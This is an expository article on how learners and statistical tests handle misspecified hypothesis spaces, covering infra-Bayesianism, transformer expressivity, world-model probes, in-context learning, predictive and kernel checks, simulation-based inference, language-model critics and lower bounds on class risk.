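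This solves the logical problem but not the practical one. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell when an answer is close enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents that reason this way also need unlimited computing power. A grain of truth also doesn't ensure good play if the players must learn the rules of the game. A Bayesian player may never try an action that it expects to be disastrous, and never discover that the action is safe. Leike and colleagues proved that players approach equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a candidate at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

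### Candidates that leave part of the world open

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, each candidate is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so no candidate has to describe the whole world. In the coin example, a candidate might be "on every toss, the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6, and it may change from toss to toss in any way". This is true of the fair coin, although the single values 0.3 and 0.6 were both false. It is also true of many processes the learner could never model in detail.

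The learner judges each action by its lowest expected value over the distributions in the set. Under the coin candidate, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 30 cents and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 40 cents. Philosophers and statisticians used such sets, called credal sets, long before Kosoy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesianism adds an offset to each distribution. In Kosoy's theory, the offset records value in situations that did not arise, so the agent's plans stay consistent as it learns.

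Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies credal sets to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In one special case, the total shortfall after N rounds grows no faster than about D²√N, where D is the number of dimensions, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. A better bound of about D√N was already known for that case. It is still unclear when a computer can run the new method efficiently.

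Infra-Bayesianism assumes only that one of the sets includes the true process, which is weaker than assuming that one candidate describes the world exactly. This helps an agent that can't model everything. But a set can still be too narrow to include the truth, and a very wide set may give such low values to every action that it offers little guidance.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

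The hypothesis spaces of current AI systems are much smaller than these theoretical ones. A transformer produces each token, or piece of output, by passing the input through a number of layers that stays the same however long the input is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and moderate size can solve.

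For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups many times. Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. If they are right, finding the ball after an arbitrarily long list of swaps is not in TC⁰, so no single transformer could find it in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

Intermediate steps remove this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap and reads it back before the next, every step is a simple lookup. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for tasks of this kind. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it grows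 only logarithmically, the steps add little.

These results concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large enough model might still track every list of swaps it is given in practice. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) also shows that pure transformers can compute even some simple combinations of two functions only if they are large enough. It compares this to question answering, where a model must first find the question in a long text and then the few passages relevant to it.

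Training narrows the range further. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested models on new sequences of operations such as sorting a list, filtering it and picking the most common item. Models that answered directly succeeded on a new sequence when it had the same overall effect as one from training. For example, sorting a list before filtering it doesn't change which vowel is most common. In the example given, the same models failed when the overall effect was new. If a test doesn't separate these cases, a model could appear to combine operations freely when it is reusing a function it already had.

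### Which rule does a trained model apply?

Researchers can find out which rules a trained model favors by seeing how it generalizes from a few examples of a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this idea, called an inductive bias probe. The researcher first names a world model, which specifies the state behind each input, such as the current position in a board game. The researcher then makes many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If the model has learned the world model, the copies should treat inputs with the same state alike and generally distinguish inputs with different states.

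Vafa and colleagues' main test used planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems whose planets moved according to Newton's laws. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). Under Newton's laws, the state of a solar system consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with labels that were simple functions of this state, and trained a copy of the transformer on each dataset. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

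They then trained the model to predict gravitational force. It did poorly in our solar system, even though they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions of the force's strength. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on one of the masses, m₁, but not on distance. As a control, they gave the true state to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Its predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that used the right state.

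A small test of language models gave similar results. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, received the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in the models' training data, so the rule was probably available to them, but they did not apply it.

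Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the board game Othello. Over 99% of the models' top-ranked moves were legal. But on new tasks, the models were more likely to confuse different boards if the boards allowed the same legal moves. They seemed to retain the information needed to choose the next move and lose some of the rest. What they retained was still useful, since after training on Othello, the transformer could tell which color had more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

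Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that retraining the orbital model to probe it destroyed what it had learned. They repeated the experiment with the model's weights unchanged, training only a linear readout of its internal activity. In new conditions, the readout's estimates of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for a model retrained in Vafa and colleagues' way. A linear readout of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model's processing accounted for much of the accuracy. The researchers blame the loss on the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass.

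This objection is persuasive about what information the model contains but less so about how the model uses it. A readout can recover a quantity that the model never applies to new tasks, which is why Vafa and colleagues looked at behavior. The lack of variety in star masses also can't explain the whole failure, because their larger force experiment used about 9,000 training systems whose stars varied in mass.

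In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbors. Training recovered only a rough map of space, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. Their simulations were simpler than the original ones, with the same central mass for every orbit.

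The rule the model learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, its internal activity closely matched the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse (R² of about 0.998) and matched the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the match with the force rose to 0.999. Predicting the next position with Newton's law requires only two recent positions. The model with the longer history could have ignored the rest, but it used them to fit a curve, which gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. In this case, researchers got the model to learn the physical law by making its hypothesis space smaller.

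### Learning new functions from a prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights (in-context learning). Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of data, determines which rules the model can find in the prompt. Researchers study this by training small transformers on lists of inputs and outputs from known functions. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) showed that a transformer trained on many linear functions could learn new ones from a prompt about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

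In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many functions the model has to see in pretraining before it can learn new ones. Each function was linear with eight coefficients, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. After pretraining on up to about 64 functions, the model behaved like a Bayesian learner whose prior contained only those functions, so it did badly on new ones. The behavior changed between 2^14 and 2^15 functions (about 16,000 and 33,000). With more functions than that, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression, which is the best method when any linear function is possible.

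The result is surprising because the training objective favors the Bayesian learner that considers only the functions in the training data. The model did slightly worse on that objective but became able to learn functions that this learner would give zero weight. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains such changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. On this account, a model stops memorizing functions when there are so many that a general method is simpler.

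The new functions in that experiment were still linear. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether a model could predict functions outside the families it was trained on. They pretrained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from either family, it identified the family and predicted well. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it predicted reasonably when one of them dominated but erratically when both contributed substantially. The predictions of a model pretrained only on lines roughly followed the line of best fit, much as those of a learner restricted to straight lines would.

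In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion. On unfamiliar tasks, their models behaved as if they were choosing a kind of function from pretraining and adjusting it to fit the prompt. Even within a familiar family of functions, a model may not be using the general method it appears to use. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) discusses evidence that transformers trained to do least squares fail when the distribution of prompts changes, which would not happen if they were doing least squares. It describes the theory of in-context learning as unsettled even for functions on which in-context learning works. All of these experiments used models much smaller than current language models and did not let them write intermediate steps, so they provide little evidence about how often such failures occur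 in deployed systems.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that a model can learn linear functions that lie well outside its training range. Each function had ten coefficients, scaled so that the function was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. During pretraining, the model saw only functions within a certain angle of one chosen point. When this limit was below about 120°, the model did well within the range and worse outside it. Above that, it did about equally well on the whole sphere. A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only the training range could not have done this, because its estimates would have stayed within that range.

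However, the model had to be trained on most of the sphere first. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a point covers about 94% of the surface. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the examples, the threshold rose to about 135°, or more than 99% of the surface.

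## Which tests can show that none of the candidate models is right?

Checking whether the best candidate fits the data well requires a separate test, because comparing the candidates with one another shows only which fits best. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, Bayes' rule overwhelmingly favors a 0.6 chance of heads over 0.3. But a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would give 120 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 6.9. The observed 100 is 2.9 standard deviations below that average, and such a coin would give 100 heads or fewer in only about one of every 400 sets of 200 tosses. This result doesn't depend on how much better 0.6 fits than 0.3.

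Several statistical tests can show that none of the candidate models is right. Each compares some feature of the data with what a model implies about it, so it can't detect a fault that doesn't affect that feature.

### Patterns in the residuals

A residual is the observed value minus the model's prediction. If the model is right, the residuals are random noise. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes how analysts check a linear regression by looking for residuals that follow a curve, scatter more widely at some inputs than at others, or correlate with one another.

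The straight line fitted to y = x² leaves residuals of x² − x + 1/6, which are positive near both ends of the range and negative in the middle. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would hide this curve at any single point. With 400 points, however, the average residual in the middle half of the range would still be about 0.125 lower than in the outer quarters, a gap of six standard errors. With 40 points, the gap would be only two standard errors, so the fault would be harder to detect.

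A fit that looks good overall can hide a pattern in the residuals. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, describe a heated plate with a glued joint, analyzed with a simulator that assumes the plate is a single piece. The best fit looked nearly perfect, but its estimate of the material's conductivity was 12% too low, and the residuals had a pattern up to about 25 times the size of the noise.

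Residual analysis needs only the predictions and the data, though knowing the noise level helps. It misses errors that the fitted parameters compensate for. For example, if the drinks shop always cuts its prices on warm days, the model without temperature can leave residuals that look random. A pattern in the residuals can also come from something other than a wrong model. Weston and colleagues note that a simulator whose numerical grid is too coarse can misfit the data even when its physics is right.

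### Predictive checks

A predictive check tests whether a model can generate data that resemble the real data. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) lists three ingredients: a way of simulating datasets, a statistic that reduces a dataset to one number, and a real dataset. The analyst simulates many datasets and calculates the p-value, which is the share of them whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real dataset's.

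*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the history of predictive checks. In 1980, George Box proposed drawing a candidate model from the prior, that is, according to its starting weight, and then simulating data from it. In 1984, Donald Rubin drew the candidates from the posterior instead. In 1996, Andrew Gelman and colleagues extended the method to statistics that depend on the model's parameters as well as the data.

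For the coin, the result depends on whether the check uses the prior or the posterior. With equal starting weights, Box's check simulates about 60 heads half of the time and about 120 the other half. Almost exactly half of the simulated datasets have 100 heads or more, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the model passes, even though few simulations come close to 100. Rubin's check simulates almost entirely from the 0.6 candidate, so its p-value is about 1 in 400.

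For a fuller example, suppose 100 daily counts of calls to a help line have a mean of 4 and a variance of 10. The analyst fits a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. The check then has four steps:

1. Draw a value for the mean from the posterior, which centers near 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2.
2. Simulate 100 counts from a Poisson model with that mean.
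3. Calculate the variance of the simulated counts.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

The simulated variances center near 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The real variance is about ten standard deviations higher, so the Poisson model is clearly wrong. The result also suggests letting the underlying rate of calls vary from day to day to repair the model. In a similar example from *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025), a check on skewness leads the analyst to replace a bell curve with a lopsided distribution.

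The check would have found no misfit if the analyst had used the mean as the statistic. Fitting matches the model's mean to the data, so the simulated means would also center near 4 and the p-value would be about 0.5.

### Using the data twice

The Poisson model passes the check on the mean because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Moran and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which the model assumes a bell curve with an unknown center, but the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. With the sample mean as the statistic, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data follow a Cauchy distribution or a bell curve. In effect, the check compares the sample mean with the model's estimate of the center, and fitting brings the two together in both cases. Checking another statistic, such as the largest value, would reveal the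 problem.

Many statistics have a milder form of this problem. When the model is right, a well-calibrated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch near ½. Such a check is conservative, so it rejects models too rarely. *Rejoinder* (2008), part of a published exchange on model checking, explains that the fitted parameters shift to make up for the model's deficiencies. The check can also reject too often, since *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that a correct model can give a p-value below 0.05 as often as 10% of the time.

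Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2006), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, correct the p-value's scale by repeating the whole analysis on simulated datasets and checking where the real p-value falls among the simulated ones. This takes a lot of computing because each simulated dataset needs its own posterior. It also doesn't help when a check gives the same p-values for right and wrong models, as Moran and colleagues prove for the Cauchy example.

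Their own remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. In the Cauchy example, the probability that this holdout check rejects the bell curve approaches one as the data grow. They also fitted a model with 100 coefficients to 50 points. When the prior was too loose, the model overfitted badly, and the holdout check rejected it even though the ordinary check had not.

Holding data out leaves less for fitting and testing, which can reduce a test's power to detect faults. The result also depends on how the analyst splits the data. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, combine the results of several splits to recover some of the lost power. The leave-one-out method in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* compares each point with a prediction based on all the others.

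Some statisticians see no need to calibrate posterior predictive p-values. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes their view that such a p-value is simply the probability that the fitted model would produce data at least as extreme as the real data. This defense is fair when a model fails a check as clearly as the Poisson one did, but it is weaker when a model passes, because many wrong models also pass a conservative check.

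### Comparison with a flexible alternative

Another approach is to fit a more flexible model and check whether it does better than its extra freedom would explain. For the coin, a model that allows any chance of heads fits best at 0.5, which matches the sequence much better than 0.6. If 0.6 were right, adding one adjustable parameter would improve the fit this much only about 0.4% of the time.

This method needs an alternative model that can at least roughly express what is missing, and enough data to fit it. For example, a flexible curve relating sales to price will not reveal that temperature is missing. In some fields, even a single alternative is hard to build. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) points out that in seismology, building one can require different physical assumptions and new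 numerical methods.

A test needs more data to detect a smaller error in a model. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* recommends an index by Bruce Lindsay and Liawei Liu, which is roughly the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. For example, suppose a coin is fair and a test at the 5% level should have an 80% chance of rejecting a false model. The test needs about 190 tosses if the model puts the probability of heads at 0.6, and about 19,600 if the model puts it at 0.51.

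### Kernel tests

Kernel tests compare whole distributions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a statistic. A kernel κ(y, y′) is a measure of how similar two data points are, such as exp(−(y − y′)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for points much farther apart than ℓ. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between two distributions P and Q is

MMD² = (average κ for two draws from P) + (average κ for two draws from Q) − 2 × (average κ for one draw from each).

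If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel and MMD² is 0. Suppose instead that P is a fair coin, Q is a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, and κ is 1 when two tosses match and 0 otherwise. Two tosses of P match 50% of the time, two tosses of Q match 52% of the time, and one toss of each matches 50% of the time, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02.

This test needs only the data and samples simulated from the model. With the bell-shaped kernel above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a finite sample, however, the test can miss a real difference if ℓ is so large that all points look alike or so small that no two do.

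The Stein discrepancy uses a formula for the model instead of simulations. If the data come from the model, s(x)f(x) + f′(x) averages zero for every well-behaved function f, where s(x) is the slope of the logarithm of the model's probability density. If the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, s(x) = −x. Choosing f(x) = x then gives 1 − x², which averages 0 if the model is right and −3 if the true variance is 4. The kernel version of the test searches a large family of functions for the one whose average is farthest from zero.

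Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the slope of its logarithm, so the test works even when nobody can calculate the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. But it can miss errors in how a model divides probability between widely separated peaks. A model that splits the probability evenly between two such peaks has almost the same slopes near the data as one that splits it 90 to 10.

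### Scoring the average prediction

Liu and colleagues use MMD to compare two posteriors fitted to the same data. The standard posterior balances the candidates' average log loss against closeness to the prior. The prediction-oriented posterior uses the log loss of their averaged prediction instead, so its weights q minimize

Σ_i −log(average of p_θ(y_i) under q) + D(q‖prior),

where p_θ(y_i) is the probability that candidate θ gives to observation i. The standard posterior scores each candidate separately, so as data accumulate the weight moves to the best one. The prediction-oriented posterior scores the averaged prediction, so it keeps several candidates if their average predicts better than any of them alone. For the coin, the standard posterior puts almost all of its weight on 0.6. The prediction-oriented one puts about 34% on 0.3 and 66% on 0.6, and its average chance of heads is just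 under 0.5. If one candidate were true, both posteriors would settle on it, so a lasting difference between them is evidence that none is.

To test this formally, Liu and colleagues measure the MMD between the two sets of predictions. They then simulate data from the fitted model and repeat both fits many times, to see how large the difference would be if the model were right. They tried this on three simple regressions, each in a correct and an incorrect version. In one incorrect version, the model was a straight line but the data followed a curve. For all three incorrect versions, the difference was far larger than in the simulations. In further experiments, a larger sample made the fault easier to detect. Raising the number of parameters from 5 to 50 made the fault harder to detect, but the test still rejected the wrong model with 50.

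They also applied the idea to a simulated seismic survey with 16 sensors, 256 travel times and 441 unknown wave speeds. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions, but differed visibly when some of the positions were wrong. In that case, the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors. They compared the posteriors by eye because repeating the fits many times would have taken too much computing. The comparison took only about twice as much computing as the standard analysis.

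The comparison shows that something is wrong but not which part of the model to change. In the seismic example, the estimated wave speeds differed because of an error in the sensor positions. Liu and colleagues leave the problem of locating the fault to future work. Their proof that the test has the right false alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it needs further conditions.

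The method also misses errors that averaging can't reduce. If the candidates for the fair coin were 0.6 and 0.7, no average of them would be closer to 0.5 than 0.6 is. Both posteriors would concentrate on 0.6 and so agree, though counting the heads would reveal the error.

### When the model is a simulator

Many scientific models are programs that simulate data from parameter settings, and often nobody can calculate the probability they give to a real dataset. Simulation-based inference typically trains a neural network on simulated examples to estimate the parameters from the data. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes three ways this can go wrong. The simulator may be unable to reproduce the true mechanism, the prior may give too little weight to the right settings, or the real data may lie outside the range of the training simulations. In the last case,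 the network has to extrapolate, and its answer can be biased or overconfident.

Researchers can run some checks before training the network. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) suggests first plotting summaries of the simulated data to see whether the real values fall within their range. This can miss a combination of values that is absent from the simulations. For example, the simulated people might cover the real range of heights and of weights, but include nobody who is both as tall and as light as a real person in the data. A more thorough check is to estimate the probability density of the simulated data and see whether it is exceptionally low at the real data. For high-dimensional data, such as images, researchers can look for outliers in a network's compressed representation instead.

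A wrong simulator can pass all of these checks if its settings are flexible enough to imitate the data. Failing a strict test is not always informative, because realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree, as *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) notes that the size of the gap between real and simulated data doesn't by itself show whether the posterior can be usefully corrected.

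### Language models as critics

Choosing a good statistic takes knowledge of both the model and the subject. Li and colleagues' system, CriticAL, uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write statistics as short Python programs, based on a description of the dataset and the code of the statistical model. The system calculates each statistic on the real data and on simulated data, and keeps a criticism only if the difference is significant. A correct model would fail at least one of 24 independent tests at the 5% level about 71% of the time, so CriticAL applies a Bonferroni correction, which for 24 tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/24, or about 0.002.

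In one experiment, a model of radon levels in houses left out the floor on which each measurement was taken. CriticAL produced 20 criticisms. Five were significant, and four of those identified the floor. When a language model simply inspected the data and predictions instead, the resulting revisions often added every available variable, including two irrelevant ones. On simulated data, CriticAL's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and it found more faults than standard checks of the mean and variance.

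Li and colleagues had a language model use the criticisms to revise models that experts had written for real datasets. The revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets. Some of this gain probably came from the language model's general knowledge. CriticAL's revisions predicted better by that margin than revisions by a critic that saw only the model's code on 53% of the datasets, and worse on 29%. CriticAL also has blind spots. Its language model never sees the data, and for one dataset it did not give good advice about a model that could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

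*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar critic in Auto-Psych, a system that runs psychology experiments online and proposes theories to explain the results. In each round, the critic writes eight statistics, and another agent uses those with p-values below 0.05 to write new candidate models. The system started from published theories in three areas, including how people judge whether a sequence of coin tosses looks random, and in each area it found a model that predicted people's answers better. In a preregistered follow-up in one area, with 1,108 participants, two of the three new models significantly beat the best starting model. The best new model had 17 parameters, while the starting models had at most seven. Prystawski and colleagues warn that if scientists consider only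 theories from the same agents, they could overlook good ones that those agents rarely propose.

Many AI agents still have trouble noticing that every available model is wrong. Weston and colleagues gave nine language models problems like the heated plate. Each agent could design four experiments and had to report the material's properties with ranges it was 95% sure contained the true values. The strongest agents nearly always chose the right simulator when it was on a menu, but most agents failed to recognize when none was right, though only three tasks tested this directly.

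In the 38 tasks where the simulator lacked some real physics and the agent had no correct alternative, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 62% of the time at default settings, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Opus named the missing physics in 35% of runs, Astra in 66% and Fable in 89%. With much more reasoning, Opus's ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. Testing the agents' predictions would not have exposed the errors, because in every one of these runs Opus and Astra predicted a new measurement to within their stated ranges, even when their estimates of the material's properties were wrong.

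### After a check fails

The most direct response is to add a candidate, such as a model of the help line in which the rate of calls varies from day to day. If nobody can think of a better candidate, it may be possible to use the wrong model only where it is accurate. Astra often did this by heating the sample gently, so that changes in conductivity with temperature hardly mattered. Its ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it did not name the missing physics. But telling Opus and two other Claude models to widen their ranges made no difference to how often they were right.

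Another response is to add a discrepancy term, as Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001:

data = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here δ is a flexible function that the analyst estimates along with the parameters θ. This can improve predictions, but the data may not determine how much of the fit comes from θ and how much from δ. For example, a line with a slope of 1 plus one curve can equal a line with a slope of 3 plus another curve. White and colleagues instead put adjustable corrections inside the physical equations, which limits what the corrections can do. In their example of a contaminant spreading through porous ground, combining this approach with prediction-oriented inference gave less biased parameter estimates. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) expands a simulator's model by exponential tilting, which multiplies the model's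 probabilities by an adjustable factor.

These responses all require someone to specify what the correction could look like. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 that a Bayesian learner reserve some prior weight for a catch-all hypothesis, the statement that none of the listed candidates is true. When someone thinks of a new candidate, its starting weight comes from the catch-all, so it doesn't start at zero.

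Bayes' rule needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data, but the catch-all doesn't specify one. "Neither 0.3 nor 0.6" could mean a fair coin, a coin that always lands heads, or one that alternates. If the catch-all stood for an even spread over all chances of heads between 0 and 1, it would make the observed sequence about five times as probable as a 0.6 chance of heads does. If it stood for chances above 0.9, it would make the sequence almost impossible. Either choice turns the catch-all into an ordinary candidate and still leaves out rules such as strict alternation.

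Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the probability of the data under the catch-all unspecified. The learner can still calculate the odds between the listed candidates, because those odds don't depend on the catch-all, but it can't calculate how probable any candidate is overall. A failed predictive check is a reason to take the catch-all more seriously, but Bayes' rule can't determine how much more.

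## When do the data fail to reveal a missing rule?

A failed check shows that one fitted model is wrong. It is harder to show that every rule in the hypothesis space is wrong, and with a very flexible learner it can be impossible. Müller and colleagues ask when a random sample can establish, without further assumptions about the population, that the class risk is above zero, meaning that even the best rule in the space makes mistakes.

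### Upper and lower bounds on class risk

One good rule from the class is enough to put an upper bound on the class risk. Suppose a rule gets 25% of 1,000 fresh examples wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, its population error exceeds its error on the examples by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with probability at most α. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. The rule's population error is therefore below 28.9% with 95% confidence, and so is the class risk, because the best rule in the class is at least as good.

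A lower bound on the class risk has to hold for every rule in the class, including those nobody has tried. One way to get this bound is to find the rule in the class that fits the examples best. If that rule gets 25% of 1,000 examples wrong, the best-in-class model gets at least 25% of them wrong too. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the best-in-class model then puts the class risk above 21.1% with 95% confidence, however many rules the class contains.

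This method fails when the class is flexible enough to fit the examples perfectly, because the lowest training error is then zero. Held-out data don't solve the problem, because a high error on them shows only that the fitted rule is bad. Another rule in the class might still be good.

### What matters is how much the class can memorize

The interpolation capacity of a class, N, is the size of the largest random sample that the class always has some rule to fit perfectly. For example, a straight line can fit two points, and a polynomial with ten coefficients can fit ten. Müller and colleagues call a lower bound on the class risk valid if it exceeds that risk with probability at most α, whatever the population. Whether a valid bound can be useful depends on how N compares with the number of examples, n, and with n².

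If the class can't fit the n examples perfectly, α times the lowest training error is always a valid positive lower bound on the class risk. The bound holds because, by Markov's inequality, the training error of the best model in the class exceeds 1/α times the class risk with probability at most α. At α = 0.05, a training error of 25% gives a bound of only 1.25%, but the method also works for measures of error that have no upper limit, such as squared error.

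If N is far larger than n², every valid bound is almost always zero. Müller and colleagues prove that, however bad the best candidate is,

P(lower bound > 0) ≤ α + n²/(2N).

With 1,000 examples, a class that can memorize 100 million points, and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 + 1,000,000/200,000,000 = 0.055, so any valid test certifies a flaw at most 5.5% of the time. Reporting a flaw at random 5% of the time, without using the data, would do nearly as well.

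The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one:

1. Draw N points from the real population, and treat them as the whole of an imaginary population.
2. Some rule in the class fits all N points perfectly, so the class risk in the imaginary population is zero. A valid test can announce a flaw there with probability at most α.
3. Draw n examples from the imaginary population, putting each point back after drawing it. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same point with probability 1/N, so the chance of any repeat is at most n²/(2N).
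4. If there are no repeats, the examples have the same distribution as n examples from the real population. The test can therefore announce a flaw in the real population with probability at most α + n²/(2N).

The argument covers every test, including those that hold out some of the n examples. It applies most easily to small datasets, because with a million examples the class would have to memorize far more than 500 billion points before the limit came close to α.

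### When the capacity lies between n and n²

Between n and n², the answer depends on the class, as Müller and colleagues show with two examples. One is the class of piecewise-constant rules, which divide the inputs into intervals and predict a single value in each. If a rule may have up to 100,000 intervals, the class can fit any 1,000 examples perfectly. But if one of its rules had generated the labels without noise, two of the examples would almost certainly fall in the same interval and have identical labels. As in the birthday problem, the chance that all 1,000 labels differ is below 1%. If they do all differ, a test can validly conclude that no rule in the class is perfect. With up to N intervals, a useful test becomes possible once the number of examples n is well above √N.

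Linear rules are the other example. A linear rule with d coefficients can fit d points, so its capacity is d. If such a rule generates the labels without noise, each input and its label form a point on a flat d-dimensional surface in a space with d + 1 dimensions. With two coefficients, the surface is a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Any two points lie on such a plane, so we can't tell from two examples whether the rest lie on the same plane. When the number of examples, n, is much smaller than d, points on a randomly tilted surface look almost the same as points scattered throughout the space. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 coefficients, a valid bound is therefore nearly always zero, although the same numbers allowed a useful test of the piecewise-constant rules.

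### What assumptions make possible

The linear case becomes much easier if we know something about the inputs. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that we can estimate how well the best linear rule would predict even when we have too little data to find that rule. With d input variables, the estimate takes on the order of √d labeled examples, while finding the rule takes on the order of d.

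In the simplest case, the d inputs average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and the label y also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let β be the coefficients of the best linear rule. The average of y times the input vector x is then exactly β. For two independent examples i and j, the product

y_i y_j (x_i · x_j)

therefore averages β · β, which is the share of the label's variance that the best linear rule explains. Intuitively, if a linear rule predicts well, examples with similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Each product is very noisy, but 1,000 examples supply 499,500 pairs to average. With 10,000 inputs and labels that are pure noise, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.14 around zero. This is precise enough to distinguish pure noise from a label that the inputs almost fully determine, although finding the coefficients would take on the order of 10,000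 examples.

The method doesn't require the true rule to be linear. Kong and Valiant suggest using it to decide what data to collect. With a few hundred patients, researchers could estimate whether more genetic data would improve disease prediction, even if they could not yet build the predictor.

The method requires knowing how the inputs vary together, and it assumes their values are not too extreme. The correlations can be estimated from unlabeled examples, but estimating them well takes at least on the order of d examples. If the correlations are unknown, weaker versions of the result still hold under additional conditions. Kong and Valiant prove that without any such assumptions, no method can reliably distinguish a perfect linear rule from pure noise until the number of examples is proportional to d, which agrees with the result for linear rules above.

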